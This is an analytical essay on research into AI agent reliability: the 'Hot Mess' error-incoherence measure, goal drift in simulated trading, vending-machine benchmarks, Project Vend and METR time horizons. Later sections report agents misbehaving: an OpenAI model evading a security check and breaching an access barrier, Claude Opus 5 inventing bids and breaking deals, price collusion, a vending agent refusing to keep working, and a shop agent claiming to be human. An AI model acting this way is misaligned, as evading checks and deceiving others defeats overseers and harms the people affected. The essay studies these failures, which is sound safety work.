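Suppose a question has four options and the first is right. We write the first option as (1, 0, 0, 0), the second as (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. A model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each wrong one 20%, so its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The model is wrong 60% of the time, and each wrong choice is at a squared distance of 2 from the right answer, so the total error is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.72,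 so the incoherence is 0.72 / 1.2 = 0.6.

The same arithmetic gives some less intuitive results for other models:

| What the model does over many attempts | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reports a 25% chance for each option | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks an option blindly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right 40% of the time, each wrong answer 20% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
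| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that always answers that it has no idea scores 0, the same as one that always makes a particular mistake. Blind guessing scores 0.5. The last model has the highest incoherence score because it fails rarely, even though it always fails in the same way. If a model always gives the same wrong answer when it errs on a question, its incoherence on that question equals the proportion of attempts it gets right. An agent that sabotaged its work in one run out of ten, always by the same method, would therefore score 0.9.

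The squared-error version is known as the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues use it for some results, but their main measure for multiple-choice questions is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities by their logarithms:

Error = *D*(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + average of *D*(*f̄* ‖ *f*)

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the model's answer on one attempt and *f̄* is the geometric mean of its answers, rescaled to add up to 1. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second is the variance. This measure penalizes a confident mistake far more than the Brier score does, but both show the same broad trends. The researchers also tried counting right and wrong answers, but they did not compute incoherence from those counts because that method doesn't average properly over a set of questions.

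### The models and the tests

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family from Alibaba, which comes in several sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers among its weights). Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so these models are weaker than today's. There were four kinds of test:

- GPQA consists of difficult science questions and MMLU of general-knowledge questions, both multiple-choice. Each model answered every question 30 times, with ten different sets of worked examples in front of the question and three attempts for each set. The frontier models (all but Qwen3) gave a probability for each option, so that they could express doubt.
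- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults in published software. The model worked as an agent with a command line, for up to 250 messages or one hour, and tried each repair 30 times.
- A set of safety questions asked the models how they would behave in situations such as being disconnected. Some had answer options and others were open-ended.
- In a toy problem, the researchers trained small models of their own to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest value of a function.

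SWE-bench is the only benchmark that used agents. The researchers scored each software repair with unit tests, small programs that each check one thing about the software, and measured how far the repair's pattern of passes and failures was from all passes.

The incoherence score shows how reliably agents pass the tests, but not whether their failed repairs have anything in common. If a unit test passes in a proportion *p* of the runs, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These add up to an error of 1 − *p*, so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is *p*. A unit test that the agent never passes therefore contributes an incoherence of 0, even if the agent fails it in thirty different ways. The researchers also treated a run that hit the budget limit as having changed nothing, so an agent that finishes in time in only half its runs looks incoherent,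 whatever it was trying to do.

### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, and the software faults by how many actions the model took. Incoherence rose with both reasoning length and number of actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence when few actions were taken, but its incoherence rose fastest as the number of actions grew. o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones were more accurate.

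The safety questions gave similar but noisier results. The researchers turned each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how widely the answers scattered. The scatter mostly increased with reasoning length, but these questions had no right answer, so the researchers couldn't measure bias to compare it with. They also left out the multiple-choice sets that showed no noticeable trend, so their claim to have found the effect across all tasks is a bit too strong.

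Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone might explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, even though both halves were about equally accurate. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions. Each half contains only about 15 attempts, fewer than the 30 at which the estimates became stable, but this affects both halves alike.

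In another experiment, models were given a larger reasoning budget, a setting that lets them reason for longer. This improved accuracy and slightly *reduced* incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, which suggests that long reasoning does not in itself make models inconsistent. Perhaps models reason for longer when they are already unsure, making length a symptom of uncertainty rather than a cause of incoherence. Hägele and colleagues think that a larger budget probably leaves more room for correcting mistakes, which could outweigh some harm from length. They looked for such corrections by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning. The count had no clear relationship with incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher count went with more incoherence.

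The questions themselves may also explain why, within a question, longer reasoning goes with more varied answers. A short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Any model that reasons plausibly would then vary more in its answers after long arguments. The correlation would still be real, but we would learn little from it about how models pursue goals.

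### Larger models are not reliably more consistent

As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on the easiest MMLU questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent with size on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

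Wrong answer keys might explain part of the difference, because the calculation assumes every key is correct. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer counts as making a perfectly consistent error. This would matter most on easy questions, where strong models make few real errors, and it would make the strongest models look the most consistent there.

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. A blog post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this is selective, because most of the results show the opposite or no change. For example, Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of the three settings in the main comparison show a robust link between intelligence and incoherence. But one of those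 two is his 2023 survey, in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by their own impressions, and the other is the toy problem. The third setting, the only one that measured real language models, gave a mixed result. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the relationship inconsistent, which seems right.

### Small models that imitate an optimiser

The researchers designed the toy problem to test whether a model learns the right objective before it learns to pursue it reliably. They defined a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others. An ordinary program moved downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 small steps of equal length from each. Models with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict the next step from the current position, both written as strings of digits. Each model then started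 from 4,096 new points and took 2,048 steps from each without correction from the original program.

In this experiment, bias is how far the average end point lies from the bottom of the bowl, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both fell as models got larger, but bias fell much faster. Incoherence also rose with every step, although the smaller models eventually got stuck, so their end points stopped spreading. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to carry out a long series of steps towards it.

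This experiment shows that small errors can add up when nothing corrects them. It is very limited evidence about wrong goals, because every training example pointed towards the correct minimum and the models never had another objective to learn. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the related point that the small models missed the minimum because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were inclined to go somewhere else. The variance also has a different meaning here, because it comes entirely from different starting points. The models always chose their most likely next digit, so repeating a walk from the same point would have given the same result.

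Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends in small systems have often continued in capable models, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. That is a reasonable argument for expecting errors to accumulate in larger models too, but it doesn't help predict whether those models will pursue wrong goals, because there was no trend in wrong goals to extrapolate.

### Averaging many attempts

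When a task can be repeated, averaging the answers reduces variance. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As statistical theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, and bias stayed the same. In the four-option example above, averaging 32 answers would reduce the variance from 0.72 to about 0.02 and the incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.04.

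The squared bias of 0.48 would remain, even though no single wrong answer dominates and a vote among the model's 32 attempts would usually pick the right one. "Bias" in this sense can therefore come entirely from the model's uncertainty about the answer.

Agents can rarely use this remedy directly. A company can ask for 32 repairs and keep the best, but it can't average emails that have already been sent, or restore a deleted database to try again. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about irreversible actions, and expect other ways of correcting errors to reduce incoherence too.

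### The word "incoherence"

Most people would call an agent incoherent if its actions worked against each other or served no purpose. The Hot Mess paper measures something narrower, whether a model's errors recur between attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the paper shifts from this narrow meaning to the ordinary one. It gives the example of a hypothetical, very capable model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, but this doesn't show whether it can carry out a plan against someone's interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent by the paper's measure.

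A co-author of the paper conceded much of this in a reply to the post, suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreeing that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligent AI. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original blog post, which he said the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

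He accepted the point about the broken model, but said that the imaginary capable model would still be much better to face than a model with consistent errors. If it pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, he argued, that goal would probably differ between instances and change over time. It is plausible that the goal would differ between instances, and this would make it harder for them to work together towards a wrong goal. The claim that the goal would change over time needs evidence about what happens within a run, which the measure does not provide. Each run could pursue a steady goal even if the runs had no goal in common.

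### Ten routes to the same wrong end

Critics also object that varied actions can serve one constant goal. In many games, for instance, the best strategy is to choose some moves at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable player. An observer who looked only at the moves might think the player had no plan.

We can test this objection on the agent that repairs the invoicing program. Suppose its only goal is to make the failing test pass, and over ten runs it does so in ten different ways, such as switching the test off or changing what the test expects. If we score each run by whether the agent made the test pass without correcting the invoices, all ten runs have the same bad outcome, so the variance and the incoherence are both 0. That is correct, because the agent pursued the same goal in every run.

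Suppose the examiners don't know about this goal and score the program with hidden tests, as SWE-bench does. Each trick breaks only one of the ten tests, and a different one each time. Every test therefore passes in nine runs out of ten, with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. The incoherence is 0.9, so the same ten runs now look like those of an agent that errs almost at random.

The objection therefore doesn't refute the definition, since the paper measures outcomes, not the routes to them. But it shows that researchers have to score the outcome the agent cares about. MacDermott and colleagues had the same difficulty with their measure. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that they need well-defined targets, which limits what they can measure about hidden or open-ended goals.

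Consistent errors can also be mistaken for the pursuit of a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply have learned something false. The paper describes errors of this kind as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but the multiple-choice tests can't distinguish that from a misconception.

### Do the experiments support the prediction?

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the danger from wrong goals stays the same. Suppose a wrong goal adds 0.1 of bias to a model's error on both easy and hard tasks, while ordinary slips add 0.1 on easy tasks and 0.4 on hard ones. If all the slips count as variance, incoherence rises from 0.5 on easy tasks to 0.8 on hard ones, but the model pursues its wrong goal equally on both. Someone worried about that goal would need to know the absolute size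 of the bias and what caused it.

Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing. They divide bias into two parts. One comes from a model's failure to learn the objective it was trained on, and the other from a difference between that objective and what its developers intended. Variance and the first part should shrink as models improve, but the second won't, so they worry that it would come to dominate wherever developers reward the wrong thing. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. This is a significant exception to the prediction that failures will resemble industrial accidents. A company that trains agents to pass tests may well end up with agents that consistently try to pass them by any means.

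The critics also worry about a model that hides a wrong goal and behaves well until it has an opportunity to act on it. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that the “Hot Mess” paper largely assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because such a model would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted, which is what bias measures. He is right about a model that has begun to act on its goal, but a model still hiding its goal during a test would make only unintended mistakes, and those could be as inconsistent as any other model's.

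The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule takes it from each state to the next. Among all such systems, those that optimise one fixed objective have "measure zero", so the chance of picking one at random is zero, like the chance of a random dart hitting one exact point. The critical post replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, yet language models do so because developers train them to. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the comparison and said that this was his point, since developers have to work hard for every such property. But developers are working hard to build agents that solve difficult problems over long periods, and the argument gives little reason to expect that work to fail. His better argument is that companies try to reduce errors overall and pay little attention to whether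 the remaining errors are consistent.

A more promising defence starts from the common fear that AI models will become very good at achieving goals before their developers have managed to give them the right ones. Such a model should fail consistently, because it could achieve the result it was aiming for and would have no reason to vary it. If models' errors mostly vary instead, that is some evidence that this isn't happening. I think varied errors do support that conclusion, but even a defender who made this argument on the critics' forum thought the evidence extremely weak.

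### What this predicts for agents on long tasks

If the trend continues, an agent that fails a long task should often fail in a different way on the next attempt. Retrying would help more often, and an investigator would learn less about the model's tendencies from any single failure. Hägele and colleagues expect this because variations accumulate over a series of actions unless something corrects them.

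Other studies of agents have found partly similar results. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks across 11 families of models. Agents varied most on tasks that they sometimes completed and sometimes failed, and their failed runs seemed to drift gradually from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs shared. On tasks that they always failed, they varied less and tended to take the same wrong path. Inconsistency may therefore be greatest on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability and decline on harder ones. A score based on unit tests would necessarily show this decline, because a test that never passes has an incoherence of 0.

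*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) suggests that agents often don't make the corrections that would keep variations from building up. After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered to solve the task. In 72.6%, the agent kept acting without correcting the mistake, and in 38.5% the agent never mentioned it in its reasoning. Language models judged the transcripts, so these figures are approximate. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes, mostly as consequences of earlier problems. *Capable but Unreliable* emphasizes gradual drift over single early mistakes, and it isn't clear which matters more.

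If one mistake leads to many others, the errors within a run can be closely connected even though the next run goes wrong in a different way. An agent that misreads its task in the first hour may spend two days working steadily towards the wrong result. Its runs would look incoherent as a group because each goes wrong differently, but anyone who had to stop one of them would be dealing with an agent working consistently towards one result.

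High incoherence may also have several causes. Another blog post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, distinguishes agents that lose track of important information over a long run, agents that never look for it, and agents that have it and still choose badly. Its author expects the first to account for most of the incoherence in long runs, which would connect the result to goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given. Forgetting seems a more plausible cause in software repair than in multiple-choice questions, where there is much less to lose track of. The post suggests taking failed runs and showing the agent the relevant information again just before its bad decision. If the agent then chose well, the original failure would look like forgetting rather than a wrong goal. The author has not reported any results.

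## How long does a single agent hold to its goal?

An agent may go wrong late in a long run because it has lost information, because it lacks a skill needed only late in the task, or because its goal has changed. The lost information might be an instruction that has dropped out of its context or that it no longer takes into account, in which case a reminder should help. If the agent lacks a skill, it should also fail when given the difficult step as a separate task. A changed goal is the most likely explanation when the agent has the information and the skill but consistently works towards something else. Few researchers have designed long-run experiments to tell these explanations apart, but the results of existing experiments often favour one over another.

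### A portfolio manager under pressure

The most direct experiments on goal drift use a simulated investment firm. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made each agent a portfolio manager and used its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its text, to give it a goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The stocks fell into two groups, one for each goal, so the agent couldn't serve both goals with the same money. Each step covered a quarter of a year, in which the agent read the latest prices and messages and then traded.

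The researchers pressured the agents to pursue the other goal. They sent news articles about rivals doing better, emails in which investors and staff complained about the fund's direction, and distracting technical questions. Once an agent had begun to drift, it also received news praising its new strategy. None of the messages contained an instruction to change goals. The most effective ones appealed to the agents' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example with the argument that higher profits would help pension funds.

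In another test, called goal switching, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits first, as a step towards its real goal of reducing emissions. The agent had to return to that goal once the fund reached a certain size, which it could check only by using a tool.

Arike and colleagues measured drift in two ways. Drift by action compares the agent with itself in a baseline run that had no pressure and no earlier holdings:

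Drift by action = *F*(baseline) − *F*(test)

*F* is the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that suit its goal. If it invests 80% this way in the baseline run and 60% in the test, its score is 0.2. Drift by inaction applies only to goal switching, where the agent begins the final phase with stocks that it should now sell:

Drift by inaction = *H*(test) − *H*(baseline)

*H* is the share of the portfolio still in the wrong stocks at the end of the test, minus the same share in the baseline run. An agent with 45% in the test and 5% in the baseline would score 0.4. Negative scores count as 0, and the maximum is 1.

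The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After 30 steps of pressure, agents given a plain instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93 for drift by action, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When the researchers added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should completely ignore the other consideration, drift fell significantly in every case and nearly disappeared.

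The agents with the plain instruction may not have changed their goal. A human fund manager whose investors complained about pollution every quarter might reasonably conclude that they no longer wanted profit above all else. The effect of the stronger instruction supports this reading, since that instruction only ruled out a compromise. The more capable models also drifted further from profits than the weaker ones, with scores above 0.9 compared with 0.5 to 0.6, which forgetting or a lack of skill would not easily explain.

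The stronger instruction did not prevent drift when the models had to switch goals. All the models drifted more the longer they had spent pursuing profits, and more by inaction than by action. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but held on to more and more of the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted far less. It scored 0 for drift by action in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profits, and it sold nearly everything it should have.

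The researchers also asked each agent at the end what its goal was. When they combined goal switching with pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named a wrong or mixed one in a large majority of runs. Difficulty selling stocks therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4o mini's failure.

### Continuing a pattern

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drifted because their instructions were a long way back in the text. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance alone does not seem to explain the drift. The researchers next kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these nonsense replies, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern appears in their own earlier replies.

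Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The score is also hard to interpret here, because an agent that keeps writing nonsense can't trade, so it gets the maximum score without pursuing any other goal.

An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks out of habit looks as if its goal has changed to making a profit. Closing its usual market could show whether it really has that goal, much as the locked library showed the difference between the two agents in the invoicing example, but nobody seems to have tried this.

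### Drift from another agent's transcript

By March 2026, newer models largely held to their goal in the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with a stronger instruction to maximise profits. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure. Of the models they tested, only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

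The researchers then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps, and let them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and mostly increased it. Reasoning versions were more resistant, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. Most of the others varied a lot from run to run. This matters in practice because companies often have one agent take over another's work, and a model that keeps to its goal in its own runs may not do so when it continues a run that another agent started.

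Several models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. After a long transcript with a goal switch, they put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget. But an agent that invests all its new money correctly probably hasn't adopted another goal. It may have overlooked that the old holdings were part of the budget, or found the combination of buying and selling too difficult. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently when the instructions required it to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, but struggled to recover when they left this out.

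A third test reversed the goal without announcing the change. After the agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and left the rest of the transcript alone. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The new instruction was in the text they were given, so they must either have missed it or given more weight to what they had been doing.

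In a direct test, Menon and colleagues found that how strictly a model put its system prompt above later user messages did not predict how well it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed its system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most prone to drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user instead of its system prompt.

These results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of more seriously ill ones, most models recovered completely from an inherited transcript. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than trading. Both environments involve only two goals, and it is usually clear which goal an action serves, so they provide little evidence about work in which several goals compete.

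### Running a vending machine

Arike and colleagues' longest runs lasted a little over 100,000 tokens. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI safety company Andon Labs, tested agents on a simpler job for much longer. Each agent started with a simulated vending machine and $500, and had to pay a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices, and instruct a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, or about 25 million tokens, but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, although it could save and look up as many notes as it liked.

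Each model ran the business five times. The table gives results for some of the models, including the average day sales stopped for good and the average day the agent's text reached its maximum length.

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Sales stopped | Memory full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | day 102 | day 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | day 86 | day 52 |
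| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | day 35 | day 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | day 71 | day 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | day 8 | day 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | day 65 | day 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | day 25 | day 111 |

One person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on average. In its best run, it tracked the sales of every product and noticed that weekends were busier, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Such large differences between one model's runs on the same task fit the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured.

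The breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, although they came later in the day. Its attempt to fill the machine then failed. A person would have waited or checked again, but the agents went off in various directions:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. (The emails were simulated.)
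- Claude 3.5 Haiku accused its supplier of keeping the money and sent demands every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- o3-mini began to write out the names of its tools instead of using them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up and began writing stories about itself. Hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old email, realised that the goods had come, and started selling again.

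These failures began with a false belief, not a new goal. Given what Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed, protesting against the fee was a way of protecting the firm's money. But as its failed attempts accumulated in its text, it stopped doing anything that could have earned a profit. The agents seem to have lacked the skill of checking an assumption when something unexpected happened, though they all had the tools to do it.

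Backlund and Petersson doubt that the length of the text caused the breakdowns. Across the models, the day the memory filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.167), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. This is good evidence that a growing text did not cause the breakdowns by itself. It is weaker evidence against lost information as the cause, because an agent starts to lose its older text only when its memory is full, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, and one would expect the opposite if forgetting were the main problem.

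### Recent vending scores

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's money at the end, averaged over five runs. The test is still unusually long. A slide from a talk by Petersson, published by AI Engineer (2026), lists it at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown.

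TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports the highest recent figure, an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The agents were in a competitive version of the test, in which each ran its own machine and had to make more money than its rivals. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the ordinary version, so even allowing for the competition, the agents still seem to earn far less than they could.

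A final balance is a poor measure of whether an agent kept its goal. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, notes more generally that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. An agent can pursue profit all year and still price its drinks badly. The reported behaviour of Claude Opus 5 is more informative. It invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, all of which serve the goal of making more money than the others. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. These agents appear to have stuck to the business and ignored other obligations, whereas the main worry in 2025 was that agents would wander away from the business.

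### A shop with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instruction to "generate profits".

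The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes at a loss, gave away other items and let customers talk it into discounts. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

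Any of the three explanations could account for the return of the discounts. The shop's full history was too long to fit in the agent's context, so the agent may have lost the record of its decision to end them. Anthropic describes learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase. The agent may also have been bad at judging what a discount would cost. Anthropic mainly suspects that training to be a helpful assistant made the agent too willing to grant requests. In that case, the agent had acquired a competing goal before the run began, and each friendly request could lead it to act on that goal instead.

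At one point the agent also claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it stopped.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports a more successful second phase, run first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later with Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records of customers and orders, set reminders, and compare prices in a web browser. New instructions made it check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Weeks in which the business lost money became rare.

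Because so much changed at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better models. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most effective changes. These checks gave the agent the relevant information just before each decision, so their success suggests that some of the earlier losses happened because the agent lacked information when it needed it.

Anthropic also gave the shop agent a manager, another agent based on the same model, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". The manager shared the shop agent's inclinations and evidently did little to curb them.

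The agent was still eager to please after it received new models and tools. Staff could still persuade it to accept absurd proposals, such as recognising an employee as the company's chief executive after a rigged vote. Futurism reported that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over the testing, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Anthropic compares the agent to a friend who just wants to be nice. Better records don't fix this, which is some evidence that the cause is a competing goal rather than lost information. The agent may still have wanted the shop to make a profit, but it wanted to please customers more.

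### What time horizons measure

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound and the newest models' actual horizons are uncertain.

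An agent that finishes a long task must have kept working towards the result, or at least returned to it after each setback. The growth in time horizons is therefore evidence that agents can keep to a goal for longer, but it doesn't show how long they normally do so. Time horizons measure how long tasks take a human expert, and an agent may need much less time or much more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour but ran Anthropic's shop for far longer, though not profitably.

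Failure on a long task is also ambiguous, because a time horizon measures capability. An agent can fail a 20-hour task because it forgot a requirement, couldn't solve one of the problems, or turned to something else, and all three count equally as failures. METR doesn't try to tempt agents away from their tasks either, so we can't infer from a long horizon how an agent would respond to months of emails from unhappy investors.

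The 50% threshold can also make agents look too reliable, since 80% horizons are far shorter. If an agent had the same chance of going irretrievably wrong in every hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Real agents may not follow this rule, but it shows why a company that needs reliable work can't treat the 50% horizon as a safe length of time to leave an agent alone.

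### Persistence past the limits

Agents can also hold to a task too firmly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the user told the model to share its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and, after about an hour, found a way past the barrier to outside access. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check stopped it, the model disguised its next attempt.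 It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that the disguise was meant to get past the check.

The publication could have happened because the model lost track of the user's instruction after so much work. The model could also have seen both instructions and chosen the wrong one. Neither forgetting nor a lack of skill can explain the second case, in which the model referred to the very check it was evading. It may have held steadily to a goal slightly different from the one it was given, since copying someone else's answer lets it submit a correct solution without solving the problem.

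OpenAI stopped using the model, built new tests from the incidents and trained it further. The company had found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and it reports that training them to remember better produced a model that stayed within its limits for longer. This suggests that an agent can lose track of its limits and its task at different rates. Almost everything an agent reads and writes reminds it of the task, whereas a limit may appear only once, at the beginning. OpenAI's account doesn't say how often any of this happened, and the company made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the problem was forgetting.

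The company also added a monitor that follows an entire run and can pause it, because steps that look acceptable individually may add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and by July 2026 it had seen no serious evasion in several weeks of use.

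Menon and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that resistance to drift has its own risks, because an agent that can't keep to a goal for long can't do much harm with a bad one. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. A developer who saw its earlier models stop at a barrier might have concluded that they respected it, but some may only have lacked the persistence to get past it.

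## How well do agents coordinate when told to work together?

Anthropic's shop agent and its manager were a team of two, and the manager was too lenient to help much. Larger teams also have a mixed record. A team can do far more than one agent when the work divides into independent parts and somebody has divided it sensibly. Otherwise, when the work can't be divided this way, extra agents mostly interfere with each other. Agents in the teams that people have set up show little sign of finding a better arrangement unless someone gives them that job.

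### What goes wrong in a team

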